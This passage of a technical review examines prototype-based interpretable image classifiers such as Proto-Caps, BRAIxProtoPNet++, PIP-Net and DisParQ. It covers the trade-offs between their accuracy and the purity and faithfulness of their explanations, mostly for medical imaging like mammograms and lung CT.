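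Ji and colleagues show the new image beside a labelled example of the predicted class and highlight the parts that activate the same learned vectors. The example is a real image that contributes to the class average, but the vectors that define the parts are not tied to real images. Bird-MAE's prototypes are also learned vectors, and Rauch and colleagues describe no step that ties them to recordings. Their experiments test the prototype head's accuracy more than its value as an explanation.

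Turbé and colleagues reject projection on theoretical grounds. They cite theories in which people store a concept either as many examples or as an abstraction from them, and argue that a single patch is neither. ProtoS-ViT shows users heat maps of where each prototype matches. A clinician who reviewed the X-ray prototypes found that those for pneumonia marked white areas in the lungs, as a radiologist would expect. The prototypes for healthy patients marked areas outside the lungs and had no obvious medical meaning.

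Projection might reduce accuracy only slightly on frozen features, because the patch features don't change while the prototypes learn to match them. The loss might be larger when each class has only ten images, since the nearest real patch could be far from a prototype. Researchers could test this by projecting the prototypes of a trained Bird-MAE head onto their nearest training patches, refitting the final weights and measuring MAP again at one, five and ten clips per species.

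## What is added or given up to keep accuracy

Prototype models can stay accurate by giving up projection or by adding expert annotations, a second branch without prototypes, or an already trained black box. These additions can take up expert time or leave part of the prediction unexplained, and accuracy comparisons don't measure either effect.

### Expert annotations

IAIA-BL, a version of ProtoPNet for breast masses, learns partly from fine-grained expert annotations. According to Pathak and colleagues, it also classifies regions cropped around a lesion instead of whole mammograms. Cropping removes most of the healthy tissue and background before classification, but someone has to find the lesion first. A good score on crops therefore doesn't show that a model would do well on whole mammograms.

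*Proto-Caps* (Gallée, Lisson and colleagues, 2025) measured how much accuracy such annotations add to a model that grades lung nodules on CT scans. The model gives each nodule a malignancy grade from 1 to 5 for how suspicious it looks. It also grades eight attributes that radiologists use, such as roundness and margin sharpness. It represents each attribute with a capsule, a group of 16 numbers, and has 16 prototypes for each grade of an attribute. To classify a new nodule, the model replaces each capsule with the nearest prototype for that attribute. These eight prototypes determine the attribute grades, and a linear layer computes the malignancy grade from all eight. For each attribute, the user sees the training image closest to the chosen prototype.

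The 27,379 samples that Gallée and colleagues count come from roughly 1,100 to 1,400 nodules. They count every slice of a nodule as a separate sample for each radiologist who outlined it. Counting each outline of a whole nodule once gives 4,318 outlines, and three or four radiologists outlined each nodule.

In one experiment, the model received attribute grades for only some training samples. All versions still had malignancy grades and nodule outlines for every sample. The table shows percentage accuracy over five folds split by patient.

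| Training samples with attribute grades | Malignancy | Attributes, average |
|---|---|---|
| All | 93.1 ± 0.9 | 92.2 |
| 10 per cent (1,907) | 92.7 ± 1.5 | 94.6 |
| 1 per cent (190) | 92.3 ± 1.6 | 94.0 |
| None | 92.4 ± 1.0 | – |

The attribute grades add at most 0.8 points to malignancy accuracy, which is within the variation between folds. Their main benefit is that explanations can name the attributes behind a match. Without the grades, the model can still show similar nodules, but it can't identify one as a match in roundness and another as a match in margin. The experiment suggests that a hospital could get named explanations by having experts grade the attributes of 190 samples. It doesn't show how the model would perform with only 190 nodules, because it used the full set of malignancy labels throughout.

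These scores are also high partly because the measure is lenient. Gallée and colleagues count an answer as correct if it is within one grade of the truth, so a model that always answered 3 would be marked correct on every nodule graded 2, 3 or 4. This may also be why attribute accuracy didn't fall when the model had fewer attribute grades to learn from.

On the same measure, the best two-dimensional black-box model in Gallée and colleagues' comparison reached 92.3 per cent, 0.8 points below Proto-Caps. But that score comes from another paper and a different architecture. Gallée and colleagues did not train a version of their own network without prototypes, so the effect of prototypes on its accuracy is unknown.

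The recommended version of Proto-Caps also gives up projection: it displays the nearest training image but computes with the learned prototype. When Gallée and colleagues replaced each prototype with the vector of its nearest real sample, malignancy accuracy hardly changed with 16-number capsules (93.3 per cent) but fell from 93.3 to 90.5 per cent with 8-number capsules.

### A second branch without prototypes

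BRAIxProtoPNet++ relies on GlobalNet, an ordinary classifier that shares its backbone. On Wang and colleagues' private mammograms, the full model's AUC was 2.38 points higher than the original ProtoPNet's. The prototype branch alone was 1.25 points higher, a gain that must come from changes in training, including the use of GlobalNet as a teacher. Averaging the prototype branch's output with GlobalNet's added the other 1.13 points.

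Pathak and colleagues, who had to write their own version of the model because no public code existed, don't report the prototype branch separately.

Using GlobalNet as a teacher leaves the explanation intact, because the prototype branch still computes its answer from similarities. Averaging the two branches' outputs does not, because the answer then depends partly on GlobalNet. If the prototype branch gives a mammogram a 40 per cent probability of malignancy and GlobalNet gives it 80 per cent, the average is 60 per cent, and the model classifies the image as malignant even though the prototype branch favours benign. Le and colleagues note that their general formula for prototype models covers only the prototype pathway when a global branch also contributes to the prediction.

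A hospital could use GlobalNet only during training and discard it afterwards, but on Wang and colleagues' data it would lose those 1.13 points. Averaging may also help partly because two models that make different mistakes often do better together, whether or not one of them lacks prototypes. Averaging two separately trained prototype branches would test this.

Adding unexplained capacity doesn't always improve accuracy. Gallée and colleagues added capsules that had no named attribute but could still influence the malignancy grade. Accuracy fell from 93.1 per cent to 78.9 with four extra capsules, 90.4 with eight and 89.0 with sixteen. The result with four varied by 10.9 points across folds, so unstable training is a likely cause.

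### Prototypes from a trained classifier

Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024), in *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks*, avoid any loss of accuracy by starting with a trained black box and splitting its last layer into prototypes. In an ordinary classifier, the score for a class is the average of x · v over all patches x, where v is the class's weight vector. If the prototypes add up to v, then

x · v = x · p₁ + x · p₂ + … + x · pₖ

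Each prototype contributes its own share of the score and has its own heat map, and every prediction stays the same.

The method finds the prototypes for each class in three steps:

1. Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates the patch features of the class's training images as sums of k vectors with no negative entries. On birds, with k = 3, these vectors tend to correspond to the head, belly and wing.
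2. A scaling step multiplies each vector by a number so that their sum comes as close as possible to v.
3. A refinement step divides the remainder among the prototypes. It chooses the shares so that their heat maps look like those of the original vectors.

The remainder can be large. Suppose v = (2, 1, −3) and the first step finds (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). After scaling, they sum to (2, 1, 0), which leaves (0, 0, −3). The refinement step then has to assign the classifier's largest weight in magnitude to these two parts, although it belongs to neither.

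On ImageNet, with a ResNet34 backbone and three prototypes per class, the initial prototypes alone had an accuracy of 16.4 per cent. Adding the remainder restored the black box's accuracy of 75.1 per cent, compared with 65.5 per cent for a ProtoPNet with the same backbone. Most of the accuracy therefore depended on weights that the method did not find by looking for parts. This dependence was smaller with a vision transformer, whose initial prototypes alone reached 50.8 per cent, compared with 76.3 per cent when the remainder was included.

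Identical predictions are also no evidence that the explanation is right, because any k vectors that add up to v, even meaningless ones, would give the same predictions. Tan and colleagues therefore tested the prototypes separately on bird images. With ResNet34, 62.3 per cent of the prototypes marked the same body part across images, compared with 15.1 per cent for ProtoPNet. After the researchers added noise to the images, 79.5 per cent still marked the same area, compared with 53.8 per cent for ProtoPNet. With VGG-19, however, 56.9 per cent still marked the same area after noise was added, fewer than ProtoPNet's 60.4 per cent.

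These tests check where a prototype responds, but not whether the assigned remainder responds to the same visual feature as the original part. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the prototypes can't be better than the black box's features. ProtoQuant has the same limit. None of their experiments uses medical images.

### What the mammogram prototypes show

A model can be accurate even if its prototypes mean nothing to a radiologist. Pathak and colleagues checked for this on CBIS-DDSM, the only one of their three datasets with detailed lesion annotations. For each prototype, they took the ten training patches that matched it best and called the prototype relevant if at least one of them contained the centre of an annotated lesion.

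They then measured the purity of each relevant prototype. Lesions are either masses or calcifications (calcium deposits), and purity is the share of the ten patches that contain the centre of a lesion of whichever type is more common for that prototype. The table gives averages over three training runs.

| Measure | ProtoPNet | BRAIxProtoPNet++ | PIP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes in use | 400 | 400 | 90 ± 83 |
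| Relevant prototypes, per cent | 36 ± 23 | 30 ± 7 | 28 ± 5 |
| Purity by lesion type, per cent | 37 ± 2 | 22 ± 9 | 31 ± 13 |
| Detailed lesion categories covered, per cent | 12 ± 5 | 25 ± 2 | 10 ± 8 |
| Relevant prototypes with most weight on the expected class, per cent | 52 ± 5 | 61 ± 3 | 65 ± 8 |

For about two thirds of the prototypes, none of the ten best-matching patches included the centre of a lesion. This is a poor result for such a lenient test. Each patch covers about 1.4 per cent of the image, so ten patches placed at random would include a lesion centre about 13 per cent of the time. If the breast fills half the image and all ten patches fall on it, the figure rises to about 25 per cent, close to PIP-Net's 28 per cent.

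The relevant prototypes respond to lesions more often than chance would predict, but not reliably. For BRAIxProtoPNet++, an average of 2.2 of the ten best-matching patches show the more common lesion type. The other type cannot be more frequent, so on average at most 4.4 of the ten contain any lesion centre. Purity is therefore low because many of the best matches show no lesion, and also because some prototypes mix masses with calcifications.

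The link between prototypes and diagnoses is weak too. Pathak and colleagues checked whether each relevant prototype gives its largest weight to the class in which its lesion category is more common. ProtoPNet's weights passed 52 per cent of the time, while random weights would pass about half the time with two classes. ProtoPNet's explanations are also very long because nearly all 400 prototypes contribute to each prediction. PIP-Net uses about 27 per image, which makes its explanations easier to inspect, but it had the lowest AUC of the three.

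Results from CBIS-DDSM alone can't show whether these prototypes are poor because the dataset is small. It has 2,458 training images, but its lesions are also small compared with the whole mammogram, and the backbone learned its features from everyday photographs. Either of these could also explain the poor prototypes. Prototype collapse also occurs on much larger medical datasets. Training the same models on half and a quarter of CBIS-DDSM, and measuring relevance and purity each time, would show whether the prototypes get worse with less data.

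### Fine-tuning and purity

Fine-tuning can improve a model's accuracy while making its prototypes harder to interpret. *DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) tested ProtoQuant on PartImageNet, a collection of photographs with outlines of 40 kinds of object parts. It used both frozen pretrained backbones and backbones first fine-tuned with the class labels.

The table reports the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the prototype scores. Foreground purity compares the areas that prototypes mark on an object with the outlined parts. "Codebook" means that only ProtoQuant's first stage, which uses no labels, has run, and "classifier" means that the second stage, which uses class labels, has also run. Most of the fine-tuned scores are calculated from the differences that Pardyl and colleagues report.

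| Backbone and stage | Accuracy, frozen | Accuracy, fine-tuned | Purity, frozen | Purity, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-B, codebook | 85.2 | 89.1 | 82.1 | 61.2 |
| DINOv2-B, classifier | 87.8 | 88.1 | 71.7 | 62.8 |
| DINOv2-S, classifier | 85.1 | 85.6 | 72.7 | 61.8 |
| DeiT-S, classifier | 87.1 | 90.2 | 64.9 | 62.8 |

In the codebook comparison, fine-tuning raises accuracy by 3.9 points and lowers purity by 20.9. After the classifier stage, the tradeoff is worse for both DINOv2 backbones, which lose about 9 to 11 points of purity and gain half a point of accuracy or less. DeiT-S gains 3.1 points of accuracy and loses only 2.1 points of purity. Its pretraining already used class labels, which may be why its purity started lower.

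A likely explanation is that training on class labels favors features that identify the whole object. After fine-tuning, patches from a dog's ear and its leg may both look mainly like "dog", so a prototype no longer separates them. In support of this, another measure of agreement between prototypes and annotated parts fell from 68.7 to 8.1 (maximum 100) for the DINOv2-B codebook.

Training with class labels doesn't always reduce purity, however. On PartImageNet, PIP-Net's classifier stage, which follows a label-free first stage, raised accuracy from 76.9 to 87.5 per cent but lowered purity from 68.5 to 59.3. On the bird benchmark, the same stage raised accuracy from 77.8 to 88.9 per cent and also raised a purity score based on annotated body parts from 37.3 to 47.0. Bird species often differ only in details such as the head or wing, so learning to tell them apart may help a model keep parts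 separate.

Pardyl and colleagues' model, DisParQ, nearly avoids the trade-off on PartImageNet. With a frozen DINOv2-B backbone, it reaches 89.2 per cent accuracy and a purity of 81.5. A linear classifier on the backbone's summary of the image reaches 89.3 per cent accuracy. DisParQ describes each image with at most 16 parts and adds a code for how each part looks, because a wheel or a nose varies from one image to the next. Removing these codes lowers accuracy by 12.2 points.

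To keep accuracy, Pardyl and colleagues add a small transformer that combines the parts and codes into a summary of the whole image. A classifier uses this summary, so the prediction is no longer a simple sum of similarities, as it is in ProtoPNet. To estimate how much a part matters, they remove it and run the transformer again.

None of these experiments uses medical images or varies the number of training examples. They mainly give a team with 300 scans a reason to measure purity before and after fine-tuning, because the accuracy score alone would not show a drop in purity.

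### Removing poor prototypes

If accuracy depended on uninterpretable prototypes, removing them should reduce it. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* describes a way to test this, called Proto-RSet. It keeps the backbone and prototypes fixed and considers only the final weights w. Close to the best weights w\*, the training loss is approximately

loss(w) ≈ loss(w\*) + ½ (w − w\*)ᵀ H (w − w\*)

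The matrix H describes how steeply the loss rises in each direction. The weights whose loss is below a chosen limit form an ellipsoid, which is a small Rashomon set. To remove a prototype, the method searches the ellipsoid for a point where that prototype's weight is zero. If there is none, it warns the user.

Consider two prototypes that match almost the same images. Both have a weight of 1, and H has 1 on its diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere. Setting the first weight to zero without changing the second raises the loss by 0.5. If the second weight can rise to 1.9, the loss increases by only 0.095. Removing a duplicate therefore adds little loss when the other prototype's weight can increase to compensate. If the off-diagonal entries were zero, adjusting the second weight would not help, and the loss would rise by 0.5.

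The researchers applied Proto-RSet to a ProtoPNet trained on HAM10000, a dataset of 11,720 skin-lesion images in seven categories. They judged that 10 of the model's 21 distinct prototypes duplicated another or did not focus on the lesion. Removing nine of them changed test accuracy from 70.4 to 71.0 per cent. In the Alzheimer's study described earlier, accuracy stayed the same after the researchers removed prototypes that radiologists found incoherent.

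The tenth prototype also seemed irrelevant, but Proto-RSet produced a warning against removing it. When the team removed it along with the other nine, accuracy fell to 57.9 per cent. Much of this model's accuracy therefore depended on the tenth prototype. It may have picked up an accidental feature of the photographs, or something medically useful that the team, who were not skin specialists, did not recognise.

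These results are compatible with prototypes losing purity under fine-tuning. Proto-RSet removes bad prototypes from the final calculation, but it doesn't make the remaining ones purer or change the features they rely on. The skin dataset is fairly large, so the experiment doesn't show how many prototypes a model trained on 300 images could lose.

### Whether the explanations help

Prototypes can look sensible and still misrepresent what the model computes, yet only four of the medical studies that Le and colleagues analysed most closely tested for this. For classification and segmentation, this group includes only papers from established venues that tested the effect of removing or changing the prototype component, so weak publications can't explain the low number.

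Tests of faithfulness can be weak. Gallée and colleagues used the correctness of Proto-Caps's attribute grades to predict whether its malignancy grade was correct, and this prediction was right 94.1 per cent of the time. They call this a strong relationship, but always predicting "correct" would have been right 93.1 per cent of the time, because the malignancy grade was correct for that share of nodules.

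The other, more informative test compares how heavily the attribute layer and the malignancy layer weight each number in a capsule. The two sets of weights have an average correlation of 0.62, so the named attributes seem to explain much of the malignancy grade, but not all of it.

People may also misunderstand a faithful explanation. Pardyl and colleagues showed 120 participants examples of a prototype and asked which of four regions in a new image matched it. Participants chose correctly 69 per cent of the time for DisParQ and 60 per cent for PIP-Net, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. The images were photographs of everyday things such as birds and cars, which most people can interpret more easily than a mammogram.

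In a study of Proto-Caps, six radiologists diagnosed lung nodules with the model's help. They saw its prediction alone, with attribute scores, or with both attribute scores and prototypes. The explanations tended to improve the radiologists' accuracy when the model was right, but to make a wrong diagnosis more likely when the model was wrong. The study was small, but its result goes against the hope that prototypes help doctors notice a model's mistakes.

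The model's accuracy therefore affects whether its explanations do more good than harm. Suppose explanations raise a doctor's accuracy by g points when the model is right and lower it by h points when the model is wrong. If the model is right 93 per cent of the time, the explanations help overall as long as h is less than about 13 times g. If it is right 70 per cent of the time, as on some of the small medical datasets, they help only if h is less than about 2.3 times g.

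Gallée and colleagues suggest using Proto-Caps mainly during development and testing. In clinical practice, they would have it intervene only when its output indicates that a radiologist may have missed a malignant nodule.
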